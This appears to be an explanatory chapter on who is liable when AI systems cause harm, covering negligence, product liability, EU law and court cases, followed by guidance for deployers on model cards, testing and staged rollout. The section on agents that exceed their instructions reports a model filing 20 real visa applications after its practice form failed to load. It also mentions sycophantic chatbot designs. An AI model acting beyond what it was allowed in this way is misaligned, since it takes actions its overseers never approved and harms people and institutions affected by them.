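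## Who is liable when an unforeseen use causes harm

Governments can fine companies that break AI regulations, but the fines don't compensate the people those companies have harmed. Anyone who wants compensation usually has to sue. Courts have decided few such cases about AI, so lawyers argue mostly from older disputes about machines, chemicals and employees.

Suppose the 70-year-old man whose message the rural clinic's software ranked too low had a blood clot. The clot reaches his lungs over the weekend, and he needs lifelong care that costs $2 million. He could sue the clinic, the firm that built the messaging software, or the company that developed the model.

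### Reasons for making one party pay

Arguments about who should pay usually rest on who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it most cheaply, who controlled the system and who profited from it. Here these criteria point to different parties. The developer, the firm and the clinic each knew about part of the danger and controlled part of the system. The firm and the clinic gained financially, while the developer released the model under a free licence and may have earned nothing.

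In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the question of prevention as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the product's 500-character limit gives this clinic a 1% chance each year of a $2 million loss, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The costs below are invented, and each precaution would prevent the harm.

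| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost for this clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Mark shortened messages on the nurse's screen | $200 |
| Clinic | Have a nurse read every low-scored message on Fridays | $4,000 |
| Developer | Inspect the clinic's set-up | $30,000 |

On these figures, the firm and the clinic were both careless and the developer was not. The firm could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because one change to its software protects every clinic that uses it. If the firm made a less effective change that cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $2,000, and the clinic's Friday check would no longer be worth $4,000 for this purpose. So what each party should do depends on what precautions the others have taken and whether they have told that party about them.

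The formula is less helpful for a use that nobody foresaw, because nobody could have estimated P, the probability of harm. A court then has to ask whether the company should have looked for the risk.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, argues that developers should be liable because they alone control a model's training, testing and safety mechanisms, and they use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. A developer can also correct a fault once for all its customers and spread the cost of claims through its prices. For catastrophic harm, a second model bill from the institute (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would impose strict liability, meaning the developer pays even if it took all reasonable care. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the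 developer's laboratory.

These arguments are convincing for faults in the model itself, but the developer had no control over the 500-character limit. A developer that had to pay for all its customers' mistakes might refuse to supply hospitals. It might also charge a poetry website and an emergency ward the same premium, because it couldn't tell them apart.

The security expert Bruce Schneier would place responsibility on the organisation that deploys the AI. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that a company answers for what its human writers and representatives do, so it should answer for software that does the same work. Otherwise it could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. The deployer also chose the use and could have declined it. But a rural clinic can't examine a model's training data, and it may not be able to pay $2 million.

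If all three parties share liability, each has a reason to pass on what it knows, but the patient faces three defendants who blame one another. Suppose a court sets damages at $2 million and puts 60% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the clinic and 10% on the developer, and the firm is bankrupt. If each party pays only its own share, the patient receives $800,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $2 million from either the clinic or the developer, which may then try to recover what it paid beyond its share.

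Joint and several liability is harsh on a developer that has a tenth of the fault but the most money, and many US states restrict it for that reason. Still, the patient had no say in choosing the product or its suppliers, so he should be the last to bear the bankrupt firm's share of the damages.

### Which harms a company must foresee

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The exact course of events need not have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were exploring it, and the vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. The House of Lords found in the boy's favour because the workers could have expected a child to burn himself on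 a lamp, even though they could not have expected an explosion.

The urgency model's developer therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that nobody had predicted a Portuguese-speaking farm worker who mentions his swollen leg last. Liability depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. A delayed diagnosis is less foreseeable when described as the result of another company deleting half the message than as the result of the model misjudging an unusual message, which was foreseeable. There is no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

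A model card can serve as evidence for either side. The patient's lawyer could use the card to show that the developer knew dictation might cause errors. The developer could reply that it had publicly disclosed that the test was missing, so the firm and the clinic should have run one. A court that treated the disclosure only as an admission would encourage other developers to disclose less.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

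Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. American courts use two main tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under the second test, marking shortened messages is an obvious alternative to hiding that they were cut.

It is harder to identify an alternative design for a language model, because correcting one fault can cause another, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that AI systems can change after release, so a court may struggle to decide which design to judge. In the United States, a claimant may first have to persuade the court that software is a product.

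A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. Two limits matter for model cards. First, a warning doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have improved. Second, a supplier can sometimes meet its duty by warning an informed intermediary, if it can reasonably expect the intermediary to protect the final user.

If an invented sentence in a medical note led to a patient's injury, OpenAI could argue that it had warned the engineers who built products on Whisper. The argument would be fairly strong against a company like Nabla, whose officials knew about the fault. It would be weaker if OpenAI had reason to think that integrators were ignoring the warning.

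### Components, misuse and modifications

A component maker is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless the component itself was defective or the maker played a substantial part in integrating it. A defendant can also argue that someone misused or altered the product after sale, but this defense usually fails if the defendant should have expected the misuse or alteration.

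| Defence | Where it would help the model's developer | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Component supplier | The firm's character limit caused the harm | The developer's engineers helped to set the limit |
| Misuse | An insurer uses the model to predict claims from emails | Nurses trust a low score without reading the message |
| Modification | The firm retrains the model and introduces a new error | The error was already in the original model |

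The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would put similar rules into federal law. Bexis (2025) lists four routes to liability under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it "contrary to its intended use". The rural clinic did neither. Such a rule would give developers a reason to define intended use narrowly while advertising their models broadly, unless courts also considered the advertising. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, describes a Senate bill with similar rules that also provides for joint and several liability.

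### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 will settle whether software is a product under EU law. It replaces rules from 1985, which the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes as an attempt to balance the interests of consumers and producers. The directive covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless.

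A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, such as a translation tool connected to the urgency model. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer couldn't escape liability just by listing every imaginable failure in a model card.

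Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which a company that runs a model on its own servers clearly can. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that it lost control when a customer downloaded a copy, but the argument would be weaker if the developer still offered updates.

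Not knowing about a defect is a narrow defence. Unless national law removes it, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This test covers all available knowledge, including what the manufacturer itself didn't know. The urgency model's developer would fail the test, because anyone with some dictated messages could have checked how the model handled them.

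If the clinic were in Europe, the software firm would be the manufacturer of the messaging product. The model's developer would be liable only if a defect in the model made the product defective. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. The clinic only used the product, so the patient would have to sue the clinic under national negligence law.

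The directive also addresses the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, and none can exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

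This directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss, so a Spanish applicant whom a chatbot wrongly scored 3 out of 10 could not claim under it for the lost job.

### Whether the EU needs separate AI liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make some of these other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament split over the withdrawal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied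 that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

The EU's Product Liability Directive will cover an AI product that injures someone, just as it would cover a charger that did. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but it wasn't written to compensate victims, and its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

The remaining gap is narrower than the charger comparison suggests. It includes discrimination and financial loss. It also includes harm to businesses, because only individuals can claim under the new directive, and harm during testing, before a developer has placed anything on the market. Incidents during testing revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Van Sparrentak wants a new law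 to cover testing and development, which would address that problem directly.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and the reply linked to a page that explained this.

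In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misinformed its customer and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. The tribunal rejected the idea that the airline's chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Schneier attributes that phrase to the airline, but it comes from the tribunal's summary of the airline's position.

The page with the correct information worked like a disclaimer, but it didn't protect the airline from liability. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. The case is less useful for deciding whether a developer or a deployer is liable, because Moffatt sued only the airline. The decision also came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts.

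### Workday's hiring software

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that its tools helped reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their legal agent, acting on their behalf. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020.

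Those rulings decided whether the claims could proceed, not whether the software discriminated. But they show that a supplier can't get such a case dismissed early just by saying that its customers make the decisions. American discrimination law can also cover practices whose unequal effects nobody intended, so a supplier gains little by arguing that it didn't foresee those effects. Workday would have had a better argument if its software had only stored applications for recruiters to read.

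### OpenAI's terms of use and the ChatGPT lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue, among other things, that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

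In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among its defences. It pointed out that its terms required people under 18 to have a parent's permission, banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. Under the terms, users also relied on the output at their own risk. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

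The terms are a poor basis for claiming that nobody could have foreseen this use. OpenAI had clearly thought of self-harm, since its terms banned it, and by April 2025 the company was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. Teenagers also often ignore terms of use, and California lets minors cancel many of their contracts. The terms could still help OpenAI argue that the user shared the fault.

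OpenAI's account of the repeated referrals is more relevant, because it concerns what ChatGPT did. If the account is right, the referrals may count as evidence of reasonable care. The family can reply that a system that detected the danger so often should have ended the conversations.

In February 2026, a California court ordered 12 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from product liability law. The families suing the company reply that their claims concern design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, negligence claims could continue.

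A ruling in a Florida case against Character.AI suggests a compromise. It treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction makes sense for a missing age check or a failure to end a conversation. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from the app's design but which users encounter only as words. Mondaq reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

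No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's terms protect it from the Raines' claims.

### Google's AI summaries in Germany

Google's AI Overviews answer search queries with a generated summary above the usual results. Some of these summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026).

According to PPC Land, the court ruled that Google couldn't rely on the legal protection that search engines have for other people's content. It reasoned that the summaries were worded differently from their sources and contained claims found in none of them, and that treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy.

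The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves. A notice that AI makes mistakes may lead a careful reader to open the links, but it does little for a publisher whose potential customers read the summary and go elsewhere. Any warning about the urgency model would likewise do little for the rural clinic's patient, because it would go to the software firm or the clinic.

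Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the decision as an interim injunction that ordered Google to stop repeating the claims rather than pay damages. German courts can grant such orders without finding fault, so it didn't matter whether Google could have foreseen these particular errors. Foreseeability might matter in a damages claim.

The law in Germany also remains unsettled. The Decoder reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context in early June, treating the summaries as another form of search result. Google told Reuters that it would appeal against the Munich ruling and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

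### Agents that exceed their instructions

In all four cases, a company decided what to use the software for, but an AI agent can also take a step that neither its developer nor its deployer chose. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic had asked to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department didn't process any of them.

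Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it was clearly the responsible company. Responsibility would be much less clear if an agent at the rural clinic emailed a patient's test results to a stranger, because the clinic would have granted the permissions, the software firm would have connected the tools, and the developer would have trained the model that chose the recipient.

Employment law is an imperfect comparison. An employer is generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, but often not for what they do entirely on their own account, in which case the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so excusing the clinic for the agent's unauthorised acts might leave the patient with nobody to sue. Schneier's rule, that software acts for whoever deploys it, avoids this problem, but it could make a small clinic pay for a fault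 in the model that the clinic had no way to find.

The US government has chosen to rely largely on liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that he had also refused to let the government shield AI companies. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force threatened consequences without specifying them.

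Existing liability law may not handle agents well, although Bessent and others argue that it works better than new rules. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Negligence doesn't require intent and might cover some of these cases, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. If an agent wastes a company's money, there could therefore be no liability under either kind of law.

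Members of Congress have proposed two ways to fill the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill also covers the operators of agents and includes criminal penalties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

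Under the Hawley–Murphy approach, liability would still depend on what a developer should have foreseen, because a limit is reasonable only in relation to a known danger. This approach would not help the clinic's patient, whose test results leaked without any hacking. Under Trahan's approach, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory. But the developer would then pay for harm caused by permissions it never saw, unless it could recover the money from the deployer that granted them.

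## How deployers should read model documentation

A deployer that might have to pay for a model's mistakes has good reason to read the documentation before using the model. But studies suggest that many readers misunderstand these documents, and even a clear one leaves a lot for the deployer to find out.

### How well people understand model cards

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues gave a real model card from Hugging Face to 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, a task called sentiment analysis. Almost half of the analysts couldn't work this out from the card, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't sure they were right.

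The analysts then tried a redesigned card with plainer language, warnings, results for different groups and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen of them found it easier to understand, though seeing the same model a second time may also have helped, since they had all seen the ordinary card first. Neither card helped them much in identifying uses to avoid, and one analyst asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Crisan and colleagues concluded that a card should lead to further analysis, not replace it.

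Readers outside technology companies have other complaints. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 13 people from civil society groups and six from law or regulation, who thought aloud while reading a real document, such as a Google model card. The interviewees valued the documents but suspected companies of publishing them mainly for models that make the company look good, and of using lists of limitations to pass responsibility to users. One lawyer objected that a model card separated the discussion from "the uses of the model, which is where the harms happen".

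These interviews record people's suspicions and don't measure what companies do. Some people refused to take part because the researchers worked for a technology company, so the industry's harshest critics may be missing.

### Experiments with better documents

Shorter documents seem to help people make a case. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 Americans to write two emails, each supporting or opposing an AI system. They wrote one after reading a short card and the other after reading a full report. Raters who didn't know which document a writer had used gave the card emails an average of 3.3 out of 5 and the report emails 2.1. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all did better with the card and finished sooner.

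The raters belonged to the team that designed the card, and they gave marks for covering risks and remedies, which the card itself sets out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the card led to better decisions. Some participants also found that the card lacked enough detail for a complex choice. In a small pilot study, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), 15 of 23 practitioners preferred the more detailed versions of a card. A short summary followed by the full results would probably suit both readers who want a brief card and those who want more detail.

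Documentation also helps deployers more when it links risks to particular uses. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two similar models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, then let them reconsider after reading about the models' risks. Developers and designers gave better reasons for their choices after reading reports that tied each risk to a use and suggested a remedy than after reading the risk sections of ordinary model cards. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks, which was reasonable because the researchers had chosen models with comparable faults.

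A high accuracy figure can mislead even a careful reader. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, but a third of the bad systems were also labelled highly accurate, much as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in use.

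If three of the ten systems are bad, seven of the eight with a high label are good, but if nine are bad, only one of the four with a high label is good. The labels helped people make roughly one more correct decision in ten when three or six systems were bad, but made no clear difference when nine were. A buyer should therefore trust an impressive figure less in a market with many poor products. People can also be too cautious. Participants handed over only 58% of their decisions even when the labels identified the one good system with certainty.

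### What vendors tell public agencies

Public agencies often don't get an accuracy figure. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, asks companies that sell AI to governments to complete a fact sheet with 23 open questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Many vendors described the intended use clearly, but 21 of the sheets contained no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

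The interviews help explain this. Officials hoped to use the sheets to assess products, while many vendors saw them as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes them in a searchable registry. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest treating a completed sheet as the start of a conversation with the vendor, and deployers should treat model cards the same way.

### Fixing the version and describing the use

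Suppose an American county's benefits office receives 10,000 questions a week about food and housing benefits, 8,000 in English and 2,000 in Somali. A software firm offers the office an assistant, built on a general-purpose model, that searches the county's rules and writes answers. The office wants it to reply to claimants directly.

The office should start by recording exactly what it would be using, including the dated version of the model, the firm's standing instructions, the documents the assistant searches, and any filters or length limits. Any of these can change the results, as different harnesses did for coding agents. The office should also save dated copies of the documentation. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* recommends documenting what triggers an update, who is responsible for it, and whether customers can still use the old version. If the firm can't name the version,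 the office can't match the product to a model card or be sure that its own test results still apply.

The office should then write a one-page description of its own use, preferably before reading the developer's list of intended uses, because a phrase like "customer support" is broad enough to make almost any plan look suitable. Here, the assistant will explain rules, deadlines and required documents, but it won't look up anyone's case or decide a claim. Many users will be worried and typing on a phone, and some will mix the two languages.

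The description also needs to define failure. The office counts an answer as a serious error if it could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline. Agreeing on this before the test makes it harder for staff who like the product to excuse its mistakes afterwards.

### Measured, asserted or absent

The office can use this description to check the developer's model card and the firm's product sheet. It can mark each relevant claim as measured, asserted or absent, and note how its own conditions differ from those documented.

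| What the office needs to know | What the documents contain | Mark | The office's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 91% on public exam questions | Measured | Informal questions about county rules |
| Accuracy in Somali | "Supports over 50 languages" | Asserted | 2,000 questions a week |
| Accuracy on benefits rules | "95% accurate in internal testing" | Asserted | Rules that differ by county |
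| Handling of urgent cases | "Escalates sensitive queries" | Asserted | Eviction notices, missed payments |
| Questions that mix languages | Nothing | Absent | Common among younger claimants |
| Effect of a change in the rules | Nothing | Absent | New benefit rates every October |

A claim counts as measured only if the documents give a result, describe the test cases and identify the version tested. The 95% figure is only an assertion, because nobody outside the firm knows what it asked the assistant or who graded the answers. It may be true, and the firm can make it a measured claim by sharing the test.

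A measured claim can still be of little use. The 91% figure comes from a proper test, but each exam question has one correct answer, which is the same everywhere. A claimant may ask, "they cut my money can i still get it if my son moved out", and the right answer depends on this year's county rules. The test score is weak evidence that the model reads English well and almost no evidence of how well it would advise on benefits.

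### What to do about silence

The office should treat missing information as unknown. The documents contain no evidence of whether the assistant handles mixed-language questions well or badly. For each gap, the office can ask the firm, run its own test or rule out that use.

The office should also avoid punishing candour. If one product's card reports serious errors in 4% of Somali answers and a rival's card doesn't mention Somali, the omission isn't evidence that the rival is better. It may only mean that the rival is a small firm that hasn't paid for testing. Erlei and colleagues explain that if sellers can prove quality at no cost, the good ones will do so, and buyers can assume the worst about the rest. Testing does cost money, but the office has reason to be suspicious if a firm advertises Somali and avoids a direct question about its Somali results.

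The office could put these questions to the firm:

- Which dated version of the model does the product use, how much notice will you give before changing it, and can we keep the old version?
- What instructions, filters and length limits have you added?
- Did you test the finished product or only the model? Can we see the questions and answers?
- Does another customer use it in Somali, and can we speak to them?
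- What failures have customers reported, and what did you change?

The developer, whom the office may be able to reach only through the firm, should answer a few more:

- How many Somali questions did you test, and what were the results?
- Do you know of any failures that aren't in the model card?
- Where should we send a report of a failure, and who will reply?

Deployers should ask follow-up questions when the replies they get are vague. The answers on the left come from real fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined.

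| Vendor's answer | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | How many questions did you use, who graded them, and were any in Somali? |
| Results "totally depend on the use case" | Here is a page describing ours. What is the closest use you have tested? |
| Bias managed "by a mandatory human review process" | Who reviews the answers, how many an hour, and how often do they change one? |

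### How many test questions are enough

The office's staff now need to test the assistant on their own questions, with the settings they plan to use. Suppose they choose 300 past questions at random, a caseworker writes down the correct answer to each, and the assistant makes no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, the office sets this chance to 5%:

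(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were higher, the test would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a good approximation of this upper limit. But with 10,000 answers a week, a 1% error rate would mean 100 serious errors a week. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or ten errors a week, the office would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

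Any errors in the test raise the limit.

| Serious errors in 300 answers | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors in 10,000 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 210 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 350 |

These figures hold only if the questions are independent and representative. Thirty versions each of ten questions don't count as 300 cases, because the assistant will probably get all the versions of one question right or all of them wrong. Questions taken from a single quiet month may leave out those people ask in the rush after new benefit rates come in. Past letters and phone notes may also differ from what people type into a chat window, so the office should repeat part of the test once it has real chat messages.

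A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 60 in Somali. Even if all 60 answers were correct, the true error rate in Somali could be almost 5%, which would mean nearly 100 wrong answers a week. The office therefore tests 300 questions in each language, and Somali-speaking caseworkers grade the Somali answers.

Suppose the assistant makes two serious errors in English and 12 in Somali. The best estimate of its serious error rate in English is 0.7%, or about 53 errors a week, though the true number could be almost 170. In Somali, it is 4%, or about 80 errors a week from a quarter as many questions. To judge whether these rates are acceptable, the office should also grade a sample of its own staff's past answers. If caseworkers make serious errors in 2% of answers, the assistant may well be an improvement in English, but it would be worse than the caseworkers in Somali.

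Staff should also write some difficult questions, such as one from a claimant who mentions near the end of a long message that she will be evicted tomorrow. The office must keep these results separate from those from the random sample, because they can show how the assistant fails but can't be used to estimate how often it will fail.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

The office decides not to let the assistant answer Somali questions directly. Somali-speaking staff can use it to draft answers if checking a draft is quicker than writing from scratch. The office also has to keep enough of these staff, or Somali speakers will wait longer while everyone else gets instant replies.

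In English, the assistant starts by drafting 1,000 answers a week, and caseworkers check each one before sending it. An error that occurs once in 2,000 answers had only a 14% chance of appearing in the 300-question test, but it has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in the 4,000 answers checked over the first four weeks.

Caseworkers will catch such errors only if they read carefully, which gets harder after hundreds of good drafts. A supervisor could add a few drafts with known mistakes to see how many the caseworkers notice, while making sure none of those drafts reach a claimant. If the results are good, the assistant can answer a tenth of English questions directly, then half, then all of them.

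The office could deal with the remaining errors by showing the relevant rule beside each answer and giving a phone number for anyone facing a deadline. This would be more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of such notices, some participants took them as signs of honesty and trusted the system more.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

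The assistant will be difficult to switch off once it is popular and the office has moved staff to other work. Before the launch, the office should therefore write down the conditions under which it will switch the assistant off. It should also name someone with the authority to act on those conditions, and keep a way of answering questions without the assistant.

The office might grade 100 random English answers a week and pause the assistant if three or more contain serious errors. If the error rate stays at the 0.7% found in the test, this will cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, perhaps after an update, the office has an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. The check is poor at detecting gradual decline, since it would trigger a pause in only about 15% of weeks if the error rate doubled. The office should also look at totals over several months.

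Some events should lead to a pause regardless of the weekly figures. If the assistant gives someone a wrong deadline, the office should immediately stop it from answering questions about deadlines. If the firm changes the model or the county changes its rules, staff should repeat at least part of the original test before the assistant answers questions on the affected subjects again.

### Machine-readable policy cards

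Software could apply some of these rules automatically. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes attaching a file to each AI agent that sets out what the agent may do in a particular deployment. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to refer it to a person. The file also lists what to record, which failures require an immediate review, and how to undo a change.

In one of his examples, an assistant that sorts patients can suggest a routine category only if the patient's vital signs are available, the risk score is below 0.6, the confidence score is at least 0.8, and there are no warning signs. It can never issue a diagnosis. The benefits office could similarly allow its assistant to answer questions about required documents, forbid it to tell people that they qualify for a benefit, and send any question about eviction to a caseworker.

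The proposed policy cards address a weakness of model cards. Companies could overlook OpenAI's caution about Whisper, but software can enforce a policy card's rules every time. The format also requires deployers to replace phrases such as "use with care" with specific conditions. Each version of a card has a number and a date, so an auditor can see which rules applied when something went wrong.

But a rule about eviction works only if the software recognises that a message is about eviction, which may be hardest for messages in Somali. The accompanying checking software can confirm that a policy card is complete and its dates are consistent, but not that 0.8 is a sensible threshold. Mavračić gives worked examples from banking, health care and defence, but doesn't report a trial in a working organisation. He also envisages agents reading and enforcing their own cards. His design also allows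 separate software to block forbidden actions, which would be safer because a model can misread or ignore an instruction.

A policy card also can't supply missing evidence. The office could write a rule that allows answers in Somali without knowing how often they are wrong. It needs test results before it can write good rules. For a simple assistant, it could put those rules on a sheet of paper.

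### Reporting failures to the developer

Suppose an office lets an AI assistant answer claimants directly, and in the third week a claimant complains that it told her she had 30 days to appeal when she had only 10. The office stops the assistant from answering questions about appeals and searches its records for other people who received the same answer, so that it can contact them before their deadlines pass.

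The office then removes names and other personal details and sends the firm a report with the date, the version and settings, the question, the assistant's answer, the correct answer, the harm and the number of similar cases. The firm runs the question again. If the search tool found the rules for a different benefit, the fault lies in the firm's product, and the firm should fix it, warn its other customers and update its documentation. If the tool found the right page but the model's answer misstated the rules, the firm should pass the report to the developer.

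The developer should try to reproduce the failure and add both its findings and the office's test results to the model card. For example, it could replace "Supports over 50 languages" with a more useful entry on Somali: "12 serious errors in 300 questions about benefits rules, in a customer's test of one product, March 2027. Not tested by us." The next benefits office would then know what to check. The entry should always identify the source and conditions of the test.

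Reports can easily fail to reach the model's developer. The office may not know who developed the model, and the firm may not want to admit a fault to its supplier. Bogucka and colleagues include reporting channels on their card, and every model card should do the same. The office can also ask for a contract that requires the firm to forward reports about the model and reply within, for example, ten working days. EU law will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a wrong answer that a caseworker catches in time may be just as informative.

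### What small deployers can afford

The county office can do all this at modest cost, even without technical staff. At five minutes a question, writing and grading 600 test answers takes 50 hours. Reading the documents and questioning the firm might take another 20, for a total of $2,800 at $40 an hour. The weekly check of 100 answers takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If the assistant saves staff one minute on each of the 8,000 English questions, it saves 133 hours a week.

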